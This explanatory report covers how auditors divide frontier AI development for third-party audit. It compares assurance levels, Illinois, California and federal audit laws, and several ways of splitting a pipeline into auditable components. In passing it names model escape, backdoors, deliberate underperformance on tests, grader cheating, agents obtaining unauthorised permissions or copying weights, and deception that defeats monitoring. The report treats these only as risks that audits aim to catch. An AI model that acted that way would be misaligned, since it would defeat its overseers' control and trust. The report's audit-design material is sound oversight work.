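# Dividing frontier AI development into parts for third-party audit

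## What a frontier AI audit examines and why it is divided

In a frontier AI audit, a third party systematically checks a leading AI developer's safety and security claims and practices, using non-public information. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any system no more than a year behind the state of the art. No auditor can examine everything such a developer does, so auditors divide the work into parts, look closely at some of them, and draw conclusions about the company from what they find.

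### Audit, evaluation and verification

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for closely related activities in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. Brundage and colleagues give these terms separate meanings.

Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true. For example, an auditor might check a developer's figure for the computing power used to train a model against the data centres' usage records. Evaluation means measuring or characterising a property, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. A team that tries to get a model to write working attack code is evaluating the model. An audit draws on both in a structured examination of an organisation's activities, records and technology, and ends in a statement about whether the organisation's claims are accurate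 or its conduct meets a standard. An auditor might re-run a developer's capability tests to see whether the results match, then check internal decision records to see whether staff followed the company's release procedure before launching the model.

A good evaluation result alone is weak evidence about the company, since the tested model may differ from the one customers use. Assessors also still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they want to measure, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology.

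Brundage and colleagues want audits to address four kinds of risk. Malicious users may use a system for cyberattacks or weapons development. A system may behave in ways that neither its developer nor its users intended, for example by permanently deleting important files. Thieves or saboteurs may gain access to model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) or customer data. The fourth category, "emergent social phenomena", covers harms that arise from people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. For each category, the auditor verifies the company's claims and evaluates its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and good industry practice.

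### The development pipeline

The development pipeline is the series of steps that produces a model and puts it to use. Staff first collect text, code, images and other material, and filter out what they do not want the model to learn. In pre-training, the developer trains a large neural network on this data, typically to predict the next fragment of a text, and saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training proceeds.

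Post-training turns a checkpoint into something closer to a product. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. One pre-trained model can have many post-trained variants. This stage is important enough that the Illinois legislature, which defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

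Capability testing comes next. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two steps its member developers take. Internal teams first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, they apply safeguards, test how well these work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Safeguards can be in the model itself, such as training it to refuse certain requests, or in the software around it, such as filters on inputs and outputs, limits on use, and checks on who holds an account.

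A developer may then use the model internally, for research or for writing its own software, before releasing it publicly or without planning to. Internal versions can have fewer restrictions and wider permissions than the product customers see. For a public release, the developer offers the model through a chat application or a programming interface (API), with a particular set of instructions, tools and filters. After release, staff monitor for abuse and malfunction and respond to incidents.

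An auditor can treat each of these stages as a component, a part with its own owner, inputs, outputs and evidence. An interface is a point where output passes from one component to another, such as when the pre-training team gives a checkpoint to the post-training team. The people on each side of an interface make assumptions about what the other side has done.

Computing hardware, security and governance matter at every stage. Records of how a company allocates its hardware can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned to the auditor, and a company that cannot account for its own computing may not fully know what it is doing. Weak security at any stage can undo the safeguards at a later one, because a thief who takes the weights can run the model without the public product's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen.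 Governance covers who makes decisions, who answers for them and how the company handles incidents. Examining governance also helps an auditor judge the rest of the evidence, because a risk assessment deserves less trust if its writer was under pressure to approve a launch.

### Why auditors divide the work

The most obvious reason to divide an audit is the amount there is to examine. Besides its best-known product, a frontier developer has research models, previews for partners, versions fine-tuned for single customers, and internal tools. Each may run in several configurations, and changing a filter or adding a tool can alter the risk even when the weights stay the same. For complete coverage, an auditor would have to examine all of these for each kind of risk, along with the hardware and decision-making behind them.

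Repeating all of a developer's tests is too expensive for most audits. It takes a great deal of staff time and computing, according to the Frontier Model Forum, so assessors more commonly re-run the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The Forum represents companies that would pay much of this cost and have an interest in keeping it down, but auditors describe the same constraint.

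Auditors also have limited time, because developers often change their models and the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues judge that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. An auditor who examined every component in turn would finish with findings about systems the company had already replaced.

Audits are also divided because they require different kinds of expertise. Judging whether a test measures the ability to make a pathogen takes a biologist who also understands how to test AI models. Attacking a company's network takes a different specialist, and so does reviewing the minutes of its safety committee. The Frontier Model Forum observes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor, who is responsible for the overall conclusion, to bring in subcontractors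 for particular domains.

Confidentiality is another reason to divide an audit. Model weights, training data and detailed security documents are valuable to competitors and hostile states, and privacy law or export controls may limit who can see some of them. A company can reduce the exposure by letting different auditors see different parts of its operations. It can also require auditors to work on its premises or, as in corporate mergers, use a "clean team" that sees confidential material but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Technical protections are less mature. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test secure hardware that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems outside production.

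Every division carries the risk of an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from a correct finding about one part.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much a reader can infer from an audit depends on what the auditor saw and what the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. A level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could establish with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

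The table below uses three terms for depth of technical access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access adds a full view. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
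|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several model versions, including written reasoning, with safety filters on or off; limited internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
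| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; part of the training data; records of computing use; safety cases; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of favourable tests; basic security failures | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
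| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; significant safety gaps; large undisclosed training runs, given adequate accounts of computing use; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves collusion among several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |
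| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; inspection of weights, data and configurations; short-notice visits; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

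When an audit is divided into parts, the levels differ most in how the auditor treats the parts not examined. At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system over a short period and relies heavily on formal statements by company staff about everything else. Claims about the company at this level cover only how it handles that system. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence and checks that the examined model is the one in use, but still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. At AAL-3, all of the company's activities are in scope by default, and the auditor assumes only that the monitoring works and that at least one participating auditor is honest and competent. An AAL-4 audit would have to satisfy a reader who expects the company to cheat. Its intended uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

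Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026, if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting intellectual property. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment came soon.

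The cost figures are loose estimates, which the paper describes as having "very high uncertainty". Several of its nearly fifty authors also work at organisations that assess AI systems, so they know the work and have a stake in demand for it. The levels are still a proposal. For example, the audit clause in the Illinois law sets no assurance level.

### Who calls for audits, and of what

Illinois was the first US state to require audits of frontier developers, according to a comparison with California and New York in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The audit requirement applies to "large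 frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The audit examines whether the developer complies with one section of the law. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the version that the first chamber passed), that section requires the developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that addresses ten matters. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that apply when a model crosses them, review before release or extensive internal use, security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, and the risk that a model in internal use circumvents oversight. The enacted law, *Public Act 104-0538*, keeps the items on internal use, security and governance.

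The list doesn't explicitly include training data or how training runs are conducted, so an auditor will probably examine those stages mainly where the developer's own framework covers them. The risks are also narrower than the four categories of Brundage and colleagues. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, which excludes most of the social harms.

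The developer writes the framework and sets the thresholds, and the auditor chooses the method. The engrossed Illinois bill requires only that the method be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, though the Frontier Model Forum says technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities are lacking. The bill entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may require the review to take place on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit report, which a lead auditor signs, must assess the developer's internal controls, describe any material deviations from the law and state what information the auditor reviewed.

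The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a similar annual audit and add a second check. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the auditor certifies that a developer follows its published framework, while a licensed "independent verification organization" (IVO) judges whether the framework, if followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. A company could pass the annual audit by fully following a weak framework. The IVO's assessment addresses that gap, but only at "very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

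The IVO would examine the framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, and would have to cover internal use as well as public release. It would report at least every six months. Both kinds of reviewer would have a right of access to personnel and systems as well as records, which the Illinois wording does not expressly mention. The IVO chooses the tests. It proposes its methods when it applies for a licence and may lose the licence if technology makes them obsolete. The bill also lets an IVO divide an audit by subcontracting parts of it to specialists, but the IVO remains fully responsible for the result. Its report must describe any material limit on scope or access.

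LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill entered the House on 23 July 2026 and went to committee the same day. It had not advanced further by early September. The bill would override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsor's summary lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would displace.

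California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), the two laws create a framework for IVOs and a state registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. IVO status is an additional, voluntary credential. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing IVOs on site at frontier companies.

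A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. Which components matter therefore depends on other statutes, above all SB 53, California's 2025 law on safety frameworks and incident reports. The auditor and the client can agree on a narrow scope within those statutes, but the auditor must state the scope and objectives in the report. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for IVOs, so more detailed standards may follow. It also reports that Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law for the state.

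The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the widest range of risks among the regulatory texts that Brundage and colleagues compare. They judge that it fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers emergent social phenomena. In their assessment, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover misuse and unintended behaviour only in part, and do not cover emergent social phenomena. An audit against the Code would therefore have to consider more kinds of harm than an audit against either state law. The auditor would still have to decide which components to examine, since misuse alone can involve the training data, the safeguards and the monitoring of accounts.

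On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and carries no penalties. According to the National Law Review, each company commits to internal controls on the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. Each also commits to having an internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator test those controls, and a board committee oversee the reports of both. The controls are meant to address cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the possibility that a model gains access to technical systems in unintended ways. Unlike the Illinois list, this one explicitly covers training. But the signatories did not set testing methods or auditor qualifications, or require that results be published, so each company can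 choose its auditor and agree with it on which controls to test.

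## Ways of dividing a development pipeline into parts

The laws and agreements that call for audits list matters to cover, but they leave the auditor to decide how to divide a developer's work into parts. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. Some follow the order in which staff build a model, some follow the causes of harm, and others separate the technology from the organisation around it. An auditor can also divide the developer's safety argument, claim by claim, instead of its work. The lead auditor hires specialists and sets a timetable for the chosen parts, so work that falls under none of them may go unexamined.

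### By lifecycle stage

The most familiar division follows a system from the first plan to everyday use. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) distinguishes eight stages. In the value proposition stage, leaders decide what problem the system should solve and whether AI would improve on current practice. In problem formulation, staff turn that problem into technical choices. The next six stages are data collection, data processing, statistical modelling (choosing a model and fitting it to the data), testing and validation, deployment, and monitoring.

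Dividing the pipeline into stages suits an auditor who works alongside development, because the auditor can report a fault before later work depends on it. Kim and colleagues tried their method on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The team behind one of the tools had not adequately consulted the employees who would use it. In a designer's words, the team was "building something that no one was asking for", and the tool never went into use. An outside review at the planning stage might have caught the problem before anyone trained a model.

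Kim and colleagues add a matrix because knowing the stage does not tell the auditor whom to ask. Its rows are six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. Its columns are the lifecycle stages, merged into five. Each cell records how much responsibility one group had at one stage. The published matrix is blank because responsibilities differ between systems, though they expect some cells to be similar across almost all systems, such as a high level for developers during statistical modelling. The auditor fills in the matrix by interviewing people about what they were responsible for at each stage, which tools they used, and who should have made the key decisions. If nobody claims the responsibility in a cell, or two groups each believe the other had it, the auditor has found a gap.

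The trials also showed weaknesses in dividing development by stage. Participants said that development often blends stages or returns to earlier ones. Several people had held more than one role. The housing project had gone through three successive teams, so the person answering for a stage had not always done the work. Neither system was a frontier model, and one of the six outside experts the researchers interviewed thought the method was less applicable to general-purpose AI. Stages are likely to blur more at a frontier developer, which makes many variants of each model.

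### By cause of harm

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* is by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The paper traces an AI system's effects on the world back to their causes. In this account, what a system does depends on its capabilities, its tendencies and its "affordances", which are its resources and opportunities to influence the world, such as internet access or permission to run code. Training produces the capabilities and tendencies. Decisions about deployment and security largely settle the affordances, and the company's governance shapes all of these decisions. The paper assigns five types of audit to parts of this chain.

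| Type of audit | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|
| System evaluation | What the system can do and what it tends to do, during and after training |
| Security audit | Protection against theft, misuse and the system's own escape; response to incidents |
| Deployment audit | Who gets access to which functions, and when |
| Training design audit | The data, algorithms, computing power and safety procedures planned for a training run, and the tools a model may use while it learns |
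| Governance audit | The institution's incentives and structures, and who is responsible for what |

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three sets of capabilities to show why affordances matter. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any resources it needed. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the resources it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further resources it can currently obtain. They give the example of GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could succeed by using a web browser to find a calculator. They therefore recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances, even if the developer has not retrained the system.

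An auditor who works by lifecycle stage can easily miss such changes. A model may interact with people or use the internet during training, which exposes outsiders to it much as a release would. Sharkey and colleagues argue that the distinction between training and deployment matters for risk only because it roughly tracks the affordances a system has. The overlap between training and deployment probably matters more now than when they wrote, because developers increasingly train models by having them carry out tasks with software tools.

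The five types overlap, however. A deployment auditor checks that the developer does not deliberately give a system too much access, while a security auditor checks that it doesn't get too much by accident or theft. Under the framework, either auditor could check customers' identities. Guardrails, such as a rule that a system must ask before spending money, belong to the deployment audit, or to the training design audit if they apply during training. If separate teams do these audits, each could reasonably assume that the other had covered a shared item. The framework also concentrates on extreme risks, so an auditor who wanted to examine emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, would have to extend it.

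### By layer or lens

In 2023 Jakob Mökander and colleagues proposed auditing large language models in three layers. A governance audit covers the company that provides the model, a model audit covers the model itself, and an application audit covers a product built on it. Separating the model from its applications helps when several products share the same weights but differ in their tools, users and filters. Sharkey and colleagues take from this work three tasks for a governance auditor: reviewing whether the company's structures are adequate, creating an audit trail of development, and mapping who is responsible for what. The trail and the map also help auditors of the other layers, who need to know which records exist and whom to interview.

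*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division into model, system and governance. "System" means the technical and organisational controls around a model, such as access restrictions, monitoring and incident response. The paper is about internal auditors, who report to a company's board, but an outside auditor could use the same division.

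The paper rates each layer high, medium or low on how long audit findings last and how much they cost to produce. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because users keep discovering new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and the work requires scarce AI safety specialists. Access controls and logging change more slowly, and auditors with ordinary IT and security experience can examine much of this layer. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings last longest. The ratings are judgments, not measurements. They fit the layers reasonably well, although governance findings could also go out of date quickly at a company that reorganises every few months.

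An auditor who examines only one layer risks an abstraction error. Testing a model's refusals doesn't show whether a thief could copy its weights. Testing the monitoring shows whether staff would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Gomez and colleagues give Equifax as an example for governance. The credit-reporting company had documented risk registers and incident policies, but it left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them in a major data breach in 2017. An auditor who had read only the policies could have missed those flaws.

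Brundage and colleagues propose three "lenses" that a lead auditor should combine: models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. The hardware lens covers how much computing power a company has, how secure the machines are, and how staff allocate them between development and use. This lens is the main addition, because dividing development into layers or causal categories gives an auditor less reason to examine hardware for its own sake.

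Lenses work less well for assigning tasks, because much of a developer's work belongs under all three. Brundage and colleagues put user authentication under models and systems, access to the machines under hardware, and security protocols under governance, so if each team took one lens, all three would audit part of the developer's security. A lead auditor can avoid this by first dividing the developer's work into components and then asking, for each one, what the technology does, what it runs on and who makes the decisions.

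### What makes a usable component

A heading such as "governance" or "deployment" is too broad to audit directly, so internal auditors work with smaller "auditable units". Gomez and colleagues describe these as discrete areas, such as functions, processes or systems, that one audit engagement could cover. They find the units by tracing how a particular harm could occur. Suppose someone uses a model for a catastrophic cyberattack. The developer's tests may have failed to detect the capability, managers may have released the model without giving the risk enough weight, the filters may have let the requests through, the monitoring team may have missed the pattern, and the response team may have failed to contain the attack. Each point where a control should have prevented or contained the harm is a candidate unit. Some units, such as incident response, apply to several risks.

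To be usable, a component also needs an owner, a person who can explain how it works and has the authority to fix it. Kim and colleagues begin every engagement by matching named individuals to roles. Gomez and colleagues provide a sample finding in which management's response includes an owner and a due date. "Safety culture" is not a usable component because nobody in particular runs it, although an auditor can look for signs of it in every component.

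The component's inputs and outputs have to be identifiable too. Otherwise the auditor cannot say where the examination started and stopped, or check whether what one team handed over is what the next team received. For example, a request to audit the training that turned one named checkpoint into another is specific enough, but a request to "audit the model's alignment" does not identify any inputs or outputs.

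Next, the auditor needs a criterion to compare the evidence with. It may come from a law, the developer's own framework, a public claim or accepted good practice. Sharkey and colleagues consider strict compliance audits inappropriate in areas where standards are still emerging. The auditor can still measure and describe the component there, but should not present the result as a pass. Kim and colleagues supply criteria in a grid that grades each activity from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for how staff did the work and for the results.

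Finally, the auditor must be able to obtain the evidence. Gomez and colleagues sort it into four kinds. Structural evidence includes organisation charts and policies, and procedural evidence includes internal reports and descriptions of how controls should work. Operational evidence comes from interviews, incident records and the results of internal tests. Technical evidence includes weights, logs and code. An auditor who sees only policies and procedures can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works. If the developer withholds technical evidence, Gomez and colleagues say the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain how the restriction affects the conclusion.

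Kim and colleagues' method covers both process and outcomes, but in their two trials they did not collect the data, model results or documentation needed to check outcomes. The interviews still revealed real problems, but they could not show whether either tool worked.

### The evidence each stage leaves behind

Most of the records will come from particular stages of the work, however an auditor divides it. Gomez and colleagues list examples for five phases, each with a test an auditor could apply.

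For governance and strategy, the evidence includes the developer's safety framework, its stated limits on acceptable risk, and unredacted minutes of board and risk committee meetings. The auditor can look for a decision that the framework stopped or materially changed. If there is none, the framework may have had little influence. The auditor can also check whether a release went ahead despite a documented, unresolved safety concern.

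The data phase produces records of where material came from, how staff transformed it, and what the filters removed. An auditor can check whether the filters caught known categories of harmful content. Gomez and colleagues also suggest tracing a troubling output back to the content it came from. That will often be much harder, because a model can combine information from many documents.

Model development produces saved checkpoints and a version history of training code and settings. The auditor checks these for unauthorised or undocumented changes, which could introduce a vulnerability or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

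The evidence from testing before release is the capability results and the raw logs of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The raw logs matter because a summary may omit how hard the testers tried. The auditor can also check whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the prompts the testers used.

After release, staff keep records of access to the model, security events and incidents. Near misses, such as attacks that the developer detected and blocked, show how well the controls worked. For confirmed incidents, the auditor checks whether the developer changed anything afterwards.

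The list is illustrative, and the paper does not report a trial at a developer. The list has no entry for the tasks and scoring rules of reinforcement learning, and no phase for internal use between pre-release testing and post-release monitoring. The second omission is surprising because Gomez and colleagues point out elsewhere in the paper that external assurance largely misses the risks of using frontier models internally.

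In the paper's sample finding, a company had deleted key data under its ordinary retention rules before anyone investigated the incident. An auditor who comes once a year should therefore agree with the developer in advance on which logs to keep and for how long.

### An example developer with eight components

A hypothetical developer sells access to one leading model, and its staff use agents built on an unreleased version to write code and run experiments. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In reinforcement learning, an "environment" is the setting in which the model attempts a task, and a "grader" is the program or second model that scores the attempt. The table divides the developer's work into eight components.

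| Component | Owner | Inputs | Outputs | Evidence | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Head of data | Web pages, licensed collections, model-written text; filtering rules | Filtered dataset | Source records; filter logs; samples of kept and removed documents | Did staff remove the material that the developer says it excludes? |
| Pre-training run | Head of pre-training | Filtered dataset; training code; computing allocation | Checkpoints | Code history; settings; run logs; records of computing use | Did the run use the approved data, code and amount of computing? |
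| Reinforcement-learning environments and graders | Head of reinforcement learning | Task designs; simulated tools; scoring rules | Tasks and scores for training | Environment code; grader instructions; samples of scored attempts; reports of cheating | Do high scores go to the behaviour that the developer wants? |
| Safety post-training | Head of safety training | Checkpoint; example answers; scores; written policy on model behaviour | Release candidate | Training examples; change logs; test results before and after | Does the model follow the policy, including when users try to get around it? |
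| Capability tests | Head of evaluations | Release candidate; test tasks; danger thresholds | Results; judgment on whether the model crosses a threshold | Full transcripts; test settings; failed and repeated runs | Did testers try hard enough to bring out dangerous capabilities? |
| Deployment safeguards | Head of product safety | Release candidate; test results; usage policy | Filtered service; alerts; account suspensions | Filter settings; results of attacks; monitoring logs; incident reports | Do the safeguards block or detect serious misuse in the live product? |
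| Internal agents | Head of research engineering | Unreleased model; staff instructions; tools and permissions | Code; experiment results; changes to company systems | Permission lists; logs of actions; records of human review | Can an agent take a harmful action that staff did not authorise or would not notice? |
| Weight security | Head of information security | Weights from every stage; requests for access | Stored weights; access decisions; alerts | Access logs; list of all copies; results of simulated break-ins | Could an outsider, an employee or an agent copy the weights undetected? |

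The first six components roughly follow the order of development. Internal agents and weight security are separate components because each spans several stages. The developer has weights to protect from the first checkpoint onwards, and staff may start using agents long before a public release.

The table has no separate rows for governance or hardware. The auditor examines decision-making within each component, for example by asking who approved the dataset or who could have stopped the release. Hardware appears mainly in the records of the pre-training run. Omitting these rows keeps the table short, but the lead auditor would still need to apply the hardware lens by comparing the developer's total computing use with the runs on the list.

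The rows also differ in how firm the auditor's criterion is. For capability tests, the auditor can compare the results with the developer's written thresholds. Graders are harder to audit because the criterion is the behaviour the developer wants, which the scoring rules may capture badly. The auditor would have to read a sample of highly scored attempts and judge whether they deserved their scores.

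The table's input and output columns show the interfaces between parts. Safety post-training receives a checkpoint from pre-training and scores from the graders, and the safeguards team receives test results. Some outputs, such as agent-written code that ends up in the next training run, feed back into earlier parts, so the boundaries are less firm than the table suggests.

### How finely to divide

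Eight components are convenient for an example, but a real audit would probably need more. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing company Eticas, gives a rule for deciding when to stop dividing. The taxonomy splits a risk if assessing it would require two different methods in sequence, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. The rule currently gives 70 "subcategories" of risk, and a typical comprehensive assessment covers about ten to thirty.

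The rule can be extended from risks to parts of a pipeline. For the deployment safeguards in the example, the auditor would attack the filters, check whether the monitoring had detected past misuse, and run an exercise to test incident response. These are different methods, so the rule would split the row into three. Gomez and colleagues likewise treat safety filters, monitoring and incident response as separate auditable units. The rule would split capability tests by subject, because a biologist and a security specialist would judge them differently. Environments and graders could stay together if the auditor always examined them through the same sample of scored attempts.

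The rule still needs judgment. Almost any audit involves both reading documents and running tests, so taken literally the rule would split nearly everything. Eticas itself applies it more loosely. Its taxonomy treats leakage of sensitive information as one subcategory, although auditors test separately for leakage of personal data that someone entered during use and personal data memorised from training. The two tests use different procedures and thresholds. The worst severity rating starts at a 60 per cent leakage rate for data entered during use, but at 30 per cent for memorised data, because people may not know that the model holds it. For components, a sensible reading is to split when two methods would answer different audit questions, and to keep a component whole when they provide different evidence on the same question.

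Very small components add work because each new boundary is another interface to check. Among *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could affect each other, so eight components make 28 pairs and sixteen make 120. The components in most pairs will have little to do with each other, but someone has to confirm that. If components are large, one finding may have to cover too many different things. Even a narrow component can take a long time to audit. An illustrative plan by Gomez and colleagues allots 100 days to examining tests of cyber capabilities alone.

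Eticas's taxonomy also includes a third way for sensitive information to leak, from one customer's data to another customer. Eticas has no test for this, so it keeps the entry and leaves the space for the test blank. An auditor can do the same with a component that lacks an owner, a criterion or obtainable evidence, and record why it went unexamined, so that readers don't assume it passed or did not exist.

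### Where the internal agents belong

The internal agents show how much the choice of division can affect an audit. Suppose that six weeks before a public release, the developer lets its agents start training runs on the company's computers. Until then, they could only suggest code for staff to approve.

An auditor using the five phases of Gomez and colleagues would have no obvious place for this change. The model is still in development, so monitoring after release has not begun. The auditor might see in the version history that the agents had made some changes to the training code, and check whether staff had approved them. But the new permission would not prompt a review, so the auditor might learn of it only after the agents had been starting training runs for weeks.

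Other lifecycle schemes could give a different result. Kim and colleagues define deployment as putting a model into a larger decision system, and a company's own research operation could count as one. An auditor who read the definition this way would treat the agents as already deployed, even though the model had no outside users.

Under the causal framework of Sharkey and colleagues, the new permission is itself a reason for an audit because it expands what the agents can affect. Before it took effect, the deployment auditor would ask which agents needed it, what limits applied and whether a person had to approve each run. The security auditor would check whether an agent could obtain permissions that nobody had granted. If the developer also trained the agents on the results of their work, the training design auditor would be involved too.

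The causal framework therefore gives the auditor a better chance of examining the change in time, but it spreads the agents across several audits. The lead auditor can reduce that risk by treating the agents as one component, with one team responsible for the finding and the other specialists contributing. An auditor in Illinois would also have a legal reason to include the agents, because the framework that the law requires must cover internal use.

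## Dividing the safety argument instead of the process

An auditor can also start from a developer's claim, such as "this model does not give serious help with biological weapons", and examine only the work it depends on. The auditor splits the claim into subclaims, and splits those again, until each is narrow enough to test. The result is a tree of claims with evidence from particular components at the lowest level.

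Engineers in other industries use such trees to write safety cases. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the aerospace, car and healthcare industries use them too. Each case covers only a stated use, so a case for a chat product doesn't cover the same model once it can run code on a company's servers.

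### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is what an auditor can inspect, such as test results or logs. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and writers sometimes leave it out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published case on cyber risk because it gives evidence but no argument for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

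Suppose a model fails most questions on a biology test. This is evidence that it lacks dangerous knowledge only if the questions resemble the hard parts of making a weapon, the testers tried to get its best performance, and the model did not deliberately underperform. A written argument turns each condition into a subclaim that a reader can challenge.

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case. It may contradict the claim, as when an outside researcher gets a dangerous answer from the released model. It may discredit the evidence, as when the testers used an old checkpoint. Or it may break the step from evidence to claim, as when the results are accurate but the testers gave up after a few attempts. The writer of the case records each defeater and either answers it or leaves it open, and the open ones are a good place for an auditor to start.

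Wherever a claim is split into subclaims, the auditor asks whether it could still be false if all its subclaims were true. If so, the argument is missing a subclaim.

Some of this work can run automatically. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tree for the narrow question of whether a company can rely on an AI tool that checks code for faults before programmers add it to a product. The main claim is at the root, objectives and risks are below it, and tests are the leaves. Evidence counts at a leaf only if its scope, configuration, origin and date match the system in use. The verdict is "inconclusive" if required evidence is missing, and the claim fails if a mandatory test fails.

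Higher up the tree, the program takes a weighted average of the branches' scores, *s* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*, where the weights *wᵢ* add up to one. An average can hide a weak branch. For example, three equally weighted branches that score 1, 1 and 0.4 average 0.8, enough to pass a threshold of 0.75. The tree's designer can prevent this by making that branch mandatory.

Lupo and colleagues tried the program on records of 80 runs of a code-checking tool with two OpenAI models. When they switched from one model to the other, the program rejected the old model's evidence and recalculated the verdict. They measured how quickly it did this, but not whether the tool found faults or the tree contained the right risks. Auditors of frontier developers could still use the "inconclusive" verdict for subclaims that lack evidence.

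### Modules and contracts

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way to draw a safety case. A claim is a "goal", the method of splitting a goal into smaller ones is a "strategy", and a piece of evidence is a "solution". The diagram also shows the context and assumptions under which a goal holds.

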